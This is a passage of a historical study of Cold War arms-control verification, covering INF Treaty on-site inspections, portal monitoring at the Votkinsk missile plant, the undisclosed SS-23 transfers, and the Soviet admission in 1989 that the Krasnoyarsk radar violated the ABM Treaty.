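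Velikhov could do nothing without the politicians' permission, so Amramina and Pilipenko are too generous when they claim that the scientists achieved what politicians could not. He influenced events by giving Gorbachev a practical way to do what he already wanted, and by persuading him that it was safe to let foreigners help. Gorbachev could also open the country without the scientists' help, as he did with the Stockholm agreement, for which he relied on his foreign minister and a professional diplomat.

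## The INF Treaty: inspectors at Soviet missile bases and a missile factory

Foreigners admitted to the Soviet Union under the two agreements of 1986 saw fields, roads and boreholes. Under the INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, American officers walked through Soviet missile bases, counted and measured the missiles, and watched Soviet crews destroy them. Another group of Americans moved in beside the factory that had assembled many of the missiles. Soviet officers had the same rights at American sites in Western Europe and the United States. This was deep verification in the full sense, and it began while the Soviet Union still had censorship.

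During the talks both governments had asked for even wider access. They didn't get it, largely because the American government changed its mind.

### What each side asked for in 1987

In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and agreed on the outline of a treaty. Each side would keep intermediate-range missiles with 100 warheads in all, none of them in Europe. The two sides would exchange data, inspect the destruction of the other missiles and monitor those that remained. But Gorbachev made the deal depend on limits to American research into missile defence. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a staff paper for the Senate, reports that for the rest of the year Soviet negotiators accepted the principles of verification but avoided the details.

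Gorbachev dropped his condition on 28 February 1987. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged him to do so in a memorandum three days earlier (National Security Archive, 2019). Yakovlev argued that only a major Soviet initiative would draw the Reagan administration into serious talks, and that it would also offset the damage to the country's image in Europe when Soviet nuclear tests resumed. The Politburo agreed on 26 February, the day the tests resumed.

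On 12 March American negotiators in Geneva presented their terms for verification. They wanted short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring at declared facilities, and short-notice inspections of suspect sites, which were undeclared places where the other side might be hiding missiles. The demand to inspect suspect sites became known as "any time and place", although the Americans intended to limit the number of visits. Papers Past's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*, a press report from that week, said that inspectors might even live permanently in each other's countries. The demand for on-site inspection followed from a change of standard. In the 1970s American governments had asked for "adequate" verification. Reagan's officials asked for "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains as an emphasis on on-site inspection.

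When Secretary of State George Shultz raised the subject in Moscow on 14 April, Gorbachev offered more inspection than the American government was prepared to accept. Time's *Now Super Zero* quotes the Soviet news agency's account, in which Gorbachev demanded "verification and inspection everywhere", including depots, factories and bases in third countries.

The draft treaty that Soviet negotiators produced on 27 April left out inspections of suspect sites and inspections to check the declared data, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. But it went further than the American draft in requiring inspections of test ranges, private factories and American bases abroad. In early June the Soviet delegation still could not explain important parts of its position, while Soviet spokesmen were telling the public that their plan was the more demanding one.

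The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting the "any time and place" proposal. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was explaining the treaty to the senators who would vote on it, mostly credits American persistence. Both accounts could be true if Gorbachev decided in favour of wide inspection before his ministries worked out what it would involve. He may also have offered access that he expected the Americans to refuse.

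### Why the American government drew back

On 22 July Gorbachev accepted a complete ban on intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles. About a month later, the American government withdrew its demand to station inspectors at missile factories and proposed far fewer surprise visits to suspect sites. Time called the change extraordinary for Reagan, because conservatives had long insisted on strict inspection.

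In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, anonymous American officials said the main reason for seeking limits on on-site inspections was opposition from American intelligence agencies and European allies. The CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (which intercepts foreign communications) and the Department of Energy (which builds nuclear weapons) wanted to keep Soviet inspectors away from anywhere they might see intelligence equipment or weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to Soviet officers hunting for American missiles near their own sensitive bases.

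Phyllis Oakley, the State Department's spokeswoman, denied that the government had softened its position. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, she said a complete ban needed fewer inspections than a limit of 100 warheads. In the same article, however, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the Soviets must not be able to use verification to acquire American technology unrelated to arms agreements.

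Oakley's argument was sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union hid 30 SS-20s, its main intermediate-range missile, and that American intelligence had a 5 per cent chance of spotting each of them in a given year. If the chances were independent, the probability of spotting at least one would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

or 79 per cent. Under a complete ban, one sighting would prove a breach. Under the Reykjavik limit, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s with three warheads each, so analysts would first have had to show that the missile they had seen was not one of the 33. The calculation flatters the watchers, because a government that hid all 30 missiles in one place would face a risk of only about 5 per cent.

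The U.S. government also admitted to the Senate that it needed to protect secrets. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that officials had weighed the benefits of suspect-site inspection against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and privately owned property in the United States. They decided that something short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better. The final treaty therefore contained no suspect-site inspections.

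An open state also faces the trade-off between transparency and security. The American government had to consider the rights of private companies as well as its own secrets. The Soviet government owned its arms factories, so it had no company rights to consider. The United States also needed the consent of the five allies that hosted its missiles.

The American retreat let Soviet negotiators present themselves as the champions of inspection. In a briefing paper for Shevardnadze's visit to Washington that September, the State Department (1987) warned that the Soviets were trying to convince the Western public of their seriousness and to force the United States to reject their most intrusive proposals. They insisted on the right to inspect any American military base or factory in the world, public or private, rather than refusing suspect-site inspections. In August Shevardnadze had also accepted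 challenge inspections, with no right of refusal, for a chemical weapons ban. As in 1928, such offers carried little risk as long as the other side was likely to turn them down.

In October, however, the Soviets made an offer that the Americans could easily accept. They disclosed that the first stage of the banned SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty would still allow, and proposed that American inspectors monitor the gates of the Votkinsk factory that assembled the SS-25. The Americans, who had invented factory monitoring and then abandoned it, agreed and offered the Soviets monitoring at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, in return. On some points still unsettled in November, the Soviets wanted more intrusive checks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact to 'Tilt' to Stiff Verification*.

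Soviet negotiators were less forthcoming about how inspectors would work and what data they would receive. They wanted hosts to have plenty of time to prepare for a visit, and at first they assumed that inspectors would only count the missiles they were shown. American negotiators insisted on a few hours' notice and a right to search, and the Soviets eventually agreed to both. The Soviets also put off a working group on data for several months, then handed over their figures in four instalments between 26 October and 2 December, the last six days before the signing. At Stockholm, too, Soviet negotiators had found it easier to admit inspectors than to provide data.

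Gorbachev had a strong reason to accept these terms, because the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military supported the treaty for the same reason, although many officers opposed giving up the shorter-range missiles. The large Soviet gain gives some support to the bargaining explanation, and Gorbachev's willingness to override those officers gives some to the leadership explanation.

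### Declaring, counting and destroying the missiles

The two governments set up new organisations to carry out the treaty. The American one, the On-Site Inspection Agency, inspected Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors around American ones. Harahan writes in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the agency's official history, that early plans called for up to 400 people and a budget of more than $120 million a year. The director of the FBI selected one of the agency's first deputy directors, who was responsible for counterintelligence.

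The inspectors started from the data exchange. Each side listed its missiles, launchers and support equipment as of 1 November 1987, with locations, technical details, equipment photographs and site diagrams. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives the Soviet total as 1,836 missiles at 133 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The American total was 859 missiles at 34 sites in six countries. Both sides revised their lists when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. The Soviet total rose to 1,846, as the count of shorter-range missiles rose by 31 and the count in the other categories fell by 21. The American total fell to 846.

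For 60 days from 1 July 1988, baseline inspectors checked the lists against what they found. American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, including 79 missile bases, 19 storage sites and 12 repair facilities, according to a chapter of the agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Soviet teams made 31 inspections. Together, the two sides recorded 7,681 items covered by the treaty.

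Inspectors also needed to know exactly what an SS-20 or a launcher should look like. An American team under Commander John Williams went to six Soviet sites and measured one randomly chosen example of each type of missile, launcher and other equipment. Their figures became the standard for every later American inspection, and a Soviet team compiled a similar set for American missiles. The two governments also agreed on the smallest stage or piece of equipment of each missile system that inspectors could look for. Inspectors had no right to search a room or container too small to hold that item.

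The size rule was a simple form of managed access. Inspectors could search a garage or a large crate but not a filing cabinet or a small storeroom. A base commander could keep his codes and war plans in a safe without raising suspicion that he was hiding a missile there.

Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard lieutenant who interpreted on 34 inspections, found her Soviet hosts much less formal than she had expected, well prepared, and eager to show that they were complying. The inspectors' main difficulties were heat, dust, long bus rides and hours of waiting at airports. Some Soviet soldiers told her the treaty was good for humanity, while others were sad to destroy equipment they had looked after for years.

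Elimination inspections came next. Crews destroyed ballistic missiles by blowing them up or by burning or crushing their fuel stages, and they cut up cruise missiles. The Soviets asked to destroy some missiles by launching them. American negotiators objected at first, because flight data could help a cheater keep hidden missiles reliable. They eventually allowed up to 100 launches in the first six months and banned almost all telemetry from them.

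The two sides did not destroy or inspect nuclear warheads under the treaty. Before destroying a missile, each side removed and kept its nuclear device and guidance equipment. The American government had argued for this partly because it thought verifying a warhead's destruction would be very difficult. As a result, neither side had to show the other how its warheads worked, though each could reuse the nuclear material.

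Soviet crews destroyed their first missile, an SS-12, at Saryozek in Kazakhstan in August 1988. American crews began in Texas on 8 September. The United States destroyed its last Pershing II, the ballistic missile that most worried the Soviet leadership, on 6 May 1991, and the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 on 12 May. Williams, by then a captain, signed the inspection report at Kapustin Yar with his Soviet counterpart. In all, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States destroyed 846.

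Once a site had got rid of its missiles and equipment, inspectors made a close-out inspection to confirm that activity covered by the treaty had stopped. After that, they could return only for short-notice inspections to check that no missiles had come back. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives the following totals up to June 1994.

| Type of inspection | What inspectors checked | American inspections | Soviet and Russian inspections |
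|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The declared data | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | That a site had stopped its banned activity | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | That the missiles had not returned | 105 | 105 |

The table's baseline figure for each side is three higher than the one in the agency's history, and the agency does not explain the difference. The agency also counted 290 American and 279 Soviet or Russian inspections under continuous monitoring.

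### A short-notice inspection, hour by hour

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. By June 1994 the treaty had been in force for six years, which entitled each side to 105 inspections (3 × 20 + 3 × 15). The Americans and the Russians had each made all 105, and had kept using their full allowance after the missiles were destroyed and the Soviet Union collapsed.

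General Vladimir Medvedev, who ran the Soviet inspection centre, explained the timetable in an interview with the defence ministry's newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the interview. He was describing Soviet inspections in the United States, but the treaty gave both sides the same rights.

Suppose an American team lands in Moscow, one of the official points of entry, at eight o'clock on Monday morning. Soviet escorts meet the team. The Soviet authorities know that an inspection is coming but not where. The inspectors have 24 hours to name a site, so they can wait until eight on Tuesday morning. The Soviets must then provide an aircraft and get them to the site within nine hours, by five that afternoon.

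The team can inspect the site for up to 24 hours, until five on Wednesday afternoon. The inspectors bring their own equipment. They compare the number of banned items at the site with the declared number, which should be zero after a close-out inspection. They can enter any building and look into any container big enough to hide a missile, a stage or a launcher. The host cannot call off the inspection once it has started. The inspectors then write a report, which the leaders of the American and Soviet teams sign.

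Soviet officials would have at most nine hours between learning which base the Americans had chosen and delivering them to it, which limited the time to prepare. The Americans had fought for this element of surprise, which visits to sites chosen by the host lacked. But the inspectors could choose only from sites that the Soviet Union had declared.

Medvedev's interview was a modest example of glasnost, in which a Soviet general told newspaper readers how foreign officers would inspect military bases. The article may have helped the public accept the inspections, but the inspectors would have had their timetable, list of sites and right of entry without it.

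### The factory at Votkinsk

The Votkinsk plant, west of the Ural Mountains, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25. Trucks carried and launched both missiles. The SS-25 was slightly larger, so American inspectors had to make sure that no one was smuggling out an SS-20 inside an SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). Satellites could photograph trucks leaving the factory, but not the missiles inside their canisters.

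American officials had another reason to worry about the SS-25. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*, Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, pointed out that the missile could easily take over the SS-20's targets in Europe. This reduced the treaty's military value to NATO. It also gave the Soviets less reason to cheat, because they could threaten the same targets with a missile the treaty allowed.

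The two governments agreed on a system that would identify a missile without revealing much about it. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the plant, where they watched the gate day and night and could patrol the perimeter. They checked vehicles leaving the plant for anything that might be a banned missile, and they could image the inside of every missile canister without opening it. Eight times a year, they could have the end of a canister opened and measure the stages inside.

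Inspectors first measured the outside of a canister, which ruled out vehicles too small to carry an SS-20. But an SS-20 would fit inside a canister made for the larger SS-25, and the first stages of the two missiles were so alike that an inspector could not easily tell them apart by eye. An X-ray image showed the missile's outline through the canister wall, so inspectors could compare its dimensions with those of an SS-20.

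Imaging made cheating much riskier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plant sent out 60 canisters a year and one held an SS-20. If the inspectors opened eight at random and had no other test, they would have about a 13 per cent chance (8/60) of finding it. If they imaged all 60, they would miss it only if the machine failed or someone misread the picture.

The same machine could expose secrets about the SS-25 that the Soviet Union had every right to keep. The two governments had signed a memorandum on verification procedures in December 1989, but when the American X-ray equipment was ready for use in early 1990, Soviet officials objected to the way the Americans meant to operate it. In March they sent several missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors X-ray them, and the American government protested. Both sides accepted that the treaty allowed imaging, but they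 disagreed over the rules for it, which determined how much of a permitted missile the inspectors would see. The imaging went ahead after they settled the matter.

The Americans had not checked any missile that left without an image. The dispute took place when glasnost was near its height. Soviet officials were protecting secrets about a missile their army still needed, and a freer press did not make those secrets less valuable.

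Up to six times a year, the Americans could also ask the Soviets to open the sliding garage roofs at SS-25 bases and bring the missiles out, so that satellite images would show whether any were SS-20s.

The arrangement kept inspectors at the edge of the Votkinsk factory. The American teams that toured Soviet bases in the summer of 1988 made no baseline inspection there, and the gate monitors had no need to enter the workshops. Soviet inspectors worked under similar rules at Magna, where the Hercules company had made rocket stages for the Pershing II and now made them for other missiles. Each side could check what left the other's plant without learning how it was made. The monitoring and the short-notice inspections could continue until 2001, and the treaty survived until 2019.

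### Undeclared sites and the SS-23s

The treaty permitted inspections only at specified locations, so inspectors could not search for undeclared sites. If the Soviet Union had put 50 SS-20s in a warehouse that was not on its list, no American inspector would have had the right to visit it. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, which accompanied the treaty to the Senate and is available from the Federation of American Scientists, acknowledged that the inspections were also designed to protect sensitive American and allied facilities.

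In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director said there was no guarantee that the Soviets could not hide a missile somewhere on their territory. Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would have given more assurance. By then, the CIA had helped persuade the president not to ask for them.

The American government relied on other means, such as satellites and intercepted signals, to try to find a hidden force. The ban on production and test flights would also make such a force less useful over time, since its owner could not replace the missiles or fly one to check whether the others still worked. These obstacles mattered more to a government that wanted a large, reliable force than to one that wanted to keep a few missiles in reserve.

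In 1990, after the East European communist parties had lost their monopoly on power, the Americans learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had undisclosed SS-23 missiles. The SS-23, which the Soviets called the Oka, was a new mobile type. The Soviet government had put its range at only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500, but Gorbachev agreed to include it after Shultz pressed him in April 1987. His officers resented the decision for years. Soviet crews destroyed 239 SS-23s, finishing on 27 October 1989, a few months before the Americans learned of the missiles in Eastern Europe.

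Soviet officials said the treaty did not cover the missiles because they had transferred them before it was signed. American officials replied that Soviet negotiators should have disclosed the transfers during the talks, and accused them of bad faith. The Soviet legal argument had some merit, because the treaty applied only to American and Soviet missiles. But the Soviet government had let the Americans believe that the SS-23 was about to disappear from Europe.

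Inspectors had little chance of finding these missiles. American teams visited Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988, but they had no right to enter East German or Czechoslovak army bases. The American government was partly responsible for this gap, because it had insisted on a treaty between the two superpowers. According to Richter, the Soviet Union had wanted a treaty with more members, which would have obliged West Germany to scrap its 72 Pershing IA missiles. West Germany instead promised separately to destroy them. The American proposal for suspect-site inspections would not have helped either, because it covered only places that the United States or the Soviet Union owned or operated.

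Richter writes that the allied governments on both sides voluntarily got rid of their shorter-range missiles between 1991 and 2002, without INF inspections. The missiles transferred to Eastern Europe had come to light because of political change there, not because of glasnost in the Soviet Union.

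## The Krasnoyarsk radar: from detection in 1983 to admission in 1989

In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk. The radar was at least ten storeys high, whereas an SS-23 missile could fit in a garage. Soviet officials denied for six years that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it did, and by the following May crews had begun to take it down.

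### The treaty's rule on early-warning radars

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a State Department memorandum of September 1988, Nitze and Timbie wrote that the rule existed because large radars take a long time to build. Limiting them gave each government years of notice if the other began a nationwide missile defence.

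A radar's position and direction determine how long it can track a warhead. A radar on the coast that points out to sea can warn of an attack, but the warheads soon pass over it towards targets inland. A radar deep in the interior that points across its own country can track them for longer and might guide interceptors to them, a task engineers call battle management.

The Soviet radar stood near the town of Yeniseysk, in the Krasnoyarsk region. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, the nearest border, with Mongolia, was about 750 kilometres away. The radar pointed north-east rather than towards that border, across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, including fields of intercontinental missiles.

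In a statement attached to the treaty, the two governments had agreed on one exception, that a large radar could stand anywhere if its purpose was to track objects in space. Soviet officials said this was the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, agrees that it would certainly have tracked satellites. But it was the same type as the Soviet early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, so he thinks it should have counted as an early-warning radar.

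### Why the radar stood in the wrong place

The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernise its early-warning network. Podvig's maps show that it would have covered the north-east, the only direction from which the other radars could not detect incoming missiles.

The best account of how officials chose the site comes from two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, quotes their book in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A lawful site, such as Norilsk in the far north, would have meant building in brutal weather and, according to Krepon, without the necessary infrastructure. Officials debated the choice until the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the inland site, mainly because it was cheaper. Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the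 Air* adds that the planners had already struggled to build the Pechora radar in the Arctic. Savel'yev and Detinov say no one foresaw the political complications. They were insiders writing years later, and their account makes the decision look less sinister than many Americans believed.

Twenty American senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, wrote to Reagan in 1988 that the radar was probably for battle management. They cited its power, its closeness to missile fields, and the six minutes or more of warning that the Soviet Union had given up by building it so far inland. *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* (Tsypkin, 1990), a study for the Pentagon, also described the radar as part of a deception meant to give the Soviet Union an edge in missile defence.

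The technical evidence favours the more mundane explanation. A radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. Podvig gives this type of radar a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres and a receiving antenna 80 metres across, so its beam would have been about 0.02 radians wide, or 20 kilometres across at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. Signal processing can locate a warhead more precisely than that, but the Soviet battle-management radar outside Moscow used far shorter waves and had a much narrower beam.

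Even Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, said in his speech *The Soviets and SDI* (1986) that the radar closed the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. Russia still wanted a radar in the area a generation later, and *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014) describes a nearly complete early-warning radar there. Russia could build it lawfully because the ABM Treaty had lapsed in 2002.

The General Staff probably wanted an early-warning radar and put it in a convenient but illegal place. The violation still mattered, because if a later Soviet government had decided to build a nationwide defence, it would already have had one of the parts that take longest to build.

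### What Soviet officials knew

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that the radar had been under construction for several years when the satellite found it. The Americans had therefore lost part of the warning time the treaty was supposed to give them. Their analysts did not expect the radar to work before 1987, so they still had some time left.

The Reagan administration at first called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, according to the 1985 press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. By 1985 the administration was telling Congress that the radar violated a central part of the treaty. American diplomats repeatedly raised the radar in the joint commission that handled complaints, and Soviet diplomats answered that it was for tracking satellites.

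In private, at least one Soviet official did not believe this. Vitaly Katayev worked on arms control for the Central Committee of the Communist Party. On 24 December 1986, a month after Gates's speech, Katayev (1986) wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced inland to cover the north-east. He added that the Americans disputed the space-tracking explanation. It is unclear who read the note, but it shows that someone in the party's central staff knew of the violation nearly three years before Shevardnadze admitted it.

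People without access to American intelligence were reaching the same conclusion. The Los Angeles Times reported that in April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a photograph from a Swedish commercial satellite company that showed where the radar stood.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American members of Congress and experts tour the site, a remarkable step for a closed state. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, raised the possibility that the visit was a tacit admission of a mistake. The visitors saw shoddy workmanship and no sign that the radar had been hardened to survive an attack, which some took to mean that it was not for battle management. Tsypkin replies that nobody could judge a half-finished building that way, and that the radar's purpose was irrelevant anyway. The visitors who called it a violation based their judgment on its location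 and the direction it faced, which satellites had shown years before.

On 21 November 1987, less than three weeks before the INF Treaty was signed, six senior officials sent the Central Committee a proposal on how to handle the dispute. They included Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and KGB head Viktor Chebrikov. The text is in the National Security Archive under the title *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*.

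The six officials recommended responding with a complaint about two American radars outside United States territory, a large new one already in service at Thule in Greenland and another under construction at Fylingdales in England. If that argument failed, the Soviet government could suspend work on its own radar for more than a year if the United States did the same in Britain. As a last resort, it could offer to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. Such a promise would have restricted American plans for missile defence, which Gorbachev had also tried to do at Reykjavik.

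They never argued that the radar was for tracking satellites, and recorded only that the Americans rejected the Soviet explanations. Their signatures do not suggest a quarrel between soldiers and diplomats at this stage, since Yazov signed a paper that mentioned dismantling the radar and Shevardnadze signed one that accused the Americans of doing the same thing.

### Bargaining over the radar, 1988 and 1989

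In July 1988 Reagan's advisers were debating whether to declare the radar a "material breach", meaning the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Such a declaration would have let the United States suspend all or part of the ABM Treaty. Colin Powell told the president in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* that the advisers were split. Supporters thought a government that would not act on so clear a case would never act on a subtler one. Opponents pointed out that no department wanted to suspend anything, and that a declaration without further action would look weak. Both options that Powell's staff drafted for Reagan required the Soviet Union to correct the violation before there could be a START treaty.

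Later that month Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms control official, offered to dismantle the radar without mentioning the usual demand that the Americans scrap the radars at Thule and Fylingdales. He still maintained that the Soviet radar was for tracking space objects, and said construction had stopped the previous October. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* linked his offer to the American debate about a material breach.

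The two governments reviewed the ABM Treaty in Geneva from 24 to 31 August and settled nothing. American delegates had instructions to seek an agreement to demolish both radar buildings and blow up their foundations. The Soviet side would agree only on conditions that the Americans found unacceptable. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States announced that it could not conclude a START agreement while the radar existed, and that even a complete halt in construction would not be enough. It threatened to declare a material breach but never did.

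Gorbachev then tried to save the building by offering, in a speech in Krasnoyarsk in September, to turn the radar into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz in Washington a few days later. The American notes, published as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, show Shultz asking several times whether the radar would still be there. He was interested if the Soviets meant to demolish it and build a laboratory, but if they meant to finish it and invite scientists in, they could turn it back into an early-warning radar whenever they liked.

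Shevardnadze asked Shultz to "imagine" that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and then to consider how generous its offer was. Karpov came close to conceding what the radar was for when he suggested replacing its transmitting antenna with a dish, which he said would remove any worry about early warning.

The Soviets had a better case on Thule and Fylingdales than the Americans admitted. Both sites had early-warning radars when the treaty was signed, and the Americans argued that they were allowed to modernise them. Karpov answered that none of the old radars was a phased array, a more capable type that steers its beam electronically, and that the United States could have built the new ones lawfully on its own coasts. But neither station's radar pointed across American territory, so neither could have managed a defence of it, as the Siberian radar might have done for the Soviet Union.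 The United States was the more open country, yet it turned down Shevardnadze's request to send Soviet experts to Thule. Shultz told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say", meaning that the dispute was about law.

After this meeting Nitze and Timbie drew up the minimum that the United States should accept. The Soviets would have to destroy the transmitting and receiving antennas and the buildings that held them, but could keep the power supply and other support structures. The aim was to end the radar's ability to give early warning and to ensure that rebuilding it would take as long as the treaty's drafters had intended.

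In October the Soviet government handed the station to the Academy of Sciences, without conceding a violation. *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted a West European ambassador in Moscow as saying that the dispute was now largely about "face", with the Americans determined to get an admission and the Soviets determined not to make one. When Gorbachev later said that the radar was being "dismantled", George H. W. Bush, the next American president, asked Reagan's advisers whether this was new, and they told him that it didn't appear to be.

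In September 1989, a year after the Krasnoyarsk offer, Gorbachev promised Bush in a letter that the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions. Shevardnadze met Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, in Wyoming that month. According to Krepon, he told Baker that the radar was for early warning and that its builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money.

### Shevardnadze's speech of 23 October 1989

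A month later Shevardnadze gave the Supreme Soviet, the working parliament, the first report of its kind on foreign policy in more than fifty years. He told the deputies that the Soviet Union had spent years defending the ABM Treaty while building a station the size of an Egyptian pyramid that "directly and openly" violated it. He said they should have asked who had decided to spend millions of roubles on the station, which the country would now also have to pay to demolish.

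In *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, Shevardnadze (1989) also attacked the invasion of Afghanistan. He said that he and Gorbachev, both junior members of the leadership in 1979, had learned of it from the radio and newspapers. He argued that foreign policy could succeed only if the state followed the same principles at home, and he presented the radar and the war as examples of what happened when a few people made decisions in secret.

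Shevardnadze's account of the radar was less candid about the leadership's part. He said that it had taken the leaders some time to learn "the whole truth", and implied that the armed forces had misled them. This may have been true in the first years, when Gorbachev's government inherited a half-built radar and an official explanation for it, but it is hard to believe of the later years. Katayev had identified the violation in 1986. The paper that Shevardnadze signed in November 1987 set out the American charge accurately, including the radar's inland position and the direction it faced, so he could have compared those facts with the treaty himself.

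His admissions were also selective. *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (1989), an American paper published ten days later, urged the Soviet government to admit next that it had worked on its own missile defences for decades. The Soviet Union was also still hiding a biological weapons programme.

Crews began dismantling the radar in the spring of 1990. In May the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* quoted an American source who said evidence of the work had appeared only in the previous few days.

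### Satellites, American pressure and glasnost

The record mostly supports crediting satellites with finding the radar, American pressure with removing it and glasnost with the public admission, though their roles overlapped.

The United States detected the radar in 1983, two years before Gorbachev came to power, and needed no Soviet cooperation to do so. Shultz said in 1988 that the congressional visit had only confirmed what the Americans already knew. But photographs could not establish what the Soviet planners had intended. The best evidence of that came from Soviet documents and memoirs that became available later.

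American pressure explains much of the decision to dismantle. The United States kept making the same demand, while the Soviets asked for less in return. In 1987 the six officials wanted a ten-year promise on the ABM Treaty in exchange for dismantling the equipment. In 1989 Gorbachev agreed to remove the radar without getting any promise. Shevardnadze told the deputies that removing it would open the way to a strategic arms agreement. He also said it would save the ABM Treaty. That was another good reason to act, because a Soviet violation gave Americans who disliked the treaty an excuse to leave it.

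Pressure worked only on a Soviet leader who wanted what the Americans were withholding. The Americans complained from 1983 to 1987, but Soviet crews kept building. The American refusal to sign START does not explain why Gorbachev gave way in September 1989 rather than a year earlier, when the Americans had made the same threat. Some Americans credit Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, with forcing Soviet concessions. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* finds from official Soviet documents that the programme caused serious concern but was not decisive in advancing the arms talks. Gorbachev's readiness to drop the ten-year condition fits that finding.

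The argument that glasnost explains the admission is that the Americans did not need a public confession. Under the settlement that Nitze and Timbie proposed, the Soviets would demolish the radar and the two governments would issue a statement expressing satisfaction with the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev could have kept his promise to Bush and said nothing more. Instead, Shevardnadze told the parliament produced by that year's contested elections that the Soviet government had broken a treaty, and he used the case to argue that legislators should have more say over defence.

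He also had diplomatic reasons for the admission. He told the deputies that it gave the Soviet Union the moral right to demand answers about Thule and Fylingdales, and a State Department official called the admission encouraging for future agreements. Without glasnost, a leader might still have confessed for those reasons, but he would have had less reason to do so in front of his own legislature. The Soviet Union had promised to dismantle the radar a month earlier, so the public confession could not have caused that promise.

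### Tsypkin on military secrecy and the public's right to know

Mikhail Tsypkin, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, judged in a study he finished in December 1990 that Soviet military openness was genuine but easy to reverse. He thought it most significant that civilians had made all the important confessions. Shevardnadze admitted the radar violation, while military commanders avoided the subject or disputed it. Another civilian, the party official Vadim Zagladin, admitted that the Soviet Union had planned for victory in a nuclear war during years when its leaders were calling such a war unwinnable.

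The armed forces were still misleading people about smaller matters. In 1989 the government published what it called the real defence budget, 77.3 billion roubles, but left out items such as the training of reserve officers at hundreds of colleges. The Warsaw Pact excluded civilian employees from its published troop numbers, saying they had no military training. Some civilians working for Soviet forces in East Germany then wrote to the newspaper *Izvestiya* that they all had to take part in drills and night alerts. Tsypkin took the printing of their letter as a hopeful sign. The 1990 press law had abolished pre-publication censorship, but the General Staff's censors still planned to pursue editors who printed military secrets, and no law defined a military secret.

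But Tsypkin was too quick to dismiss what foreigners learned from visits. In July 1989 American visitors saw a laser at the Sary Shagan test range that Pentagon publications had portrayed as a possible threat to satellites. The physicist Frank von Hippel judged it crude enough for a two-year college to build. Tsypkin objected that the hosts had shown nothing else in the area and had left specific questions unanswered. He was right that the visitors could not assess the whole Soviet laser programme, but they had gained good evidence against the claim that this laser might threaten satellites.

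Tsypkin concluded from this record that the United States could not be certain the Soviet Union was complying with arms agreements until the Soviet public had a right to know about military affairs. He did not think the new parliament had secured that right. Of the 43 members of its committee on defence and state security, twelve appeared to work in the defence industry, six were military officers and three came from the KGB. The committee's first chairman designed missile guidance systems.

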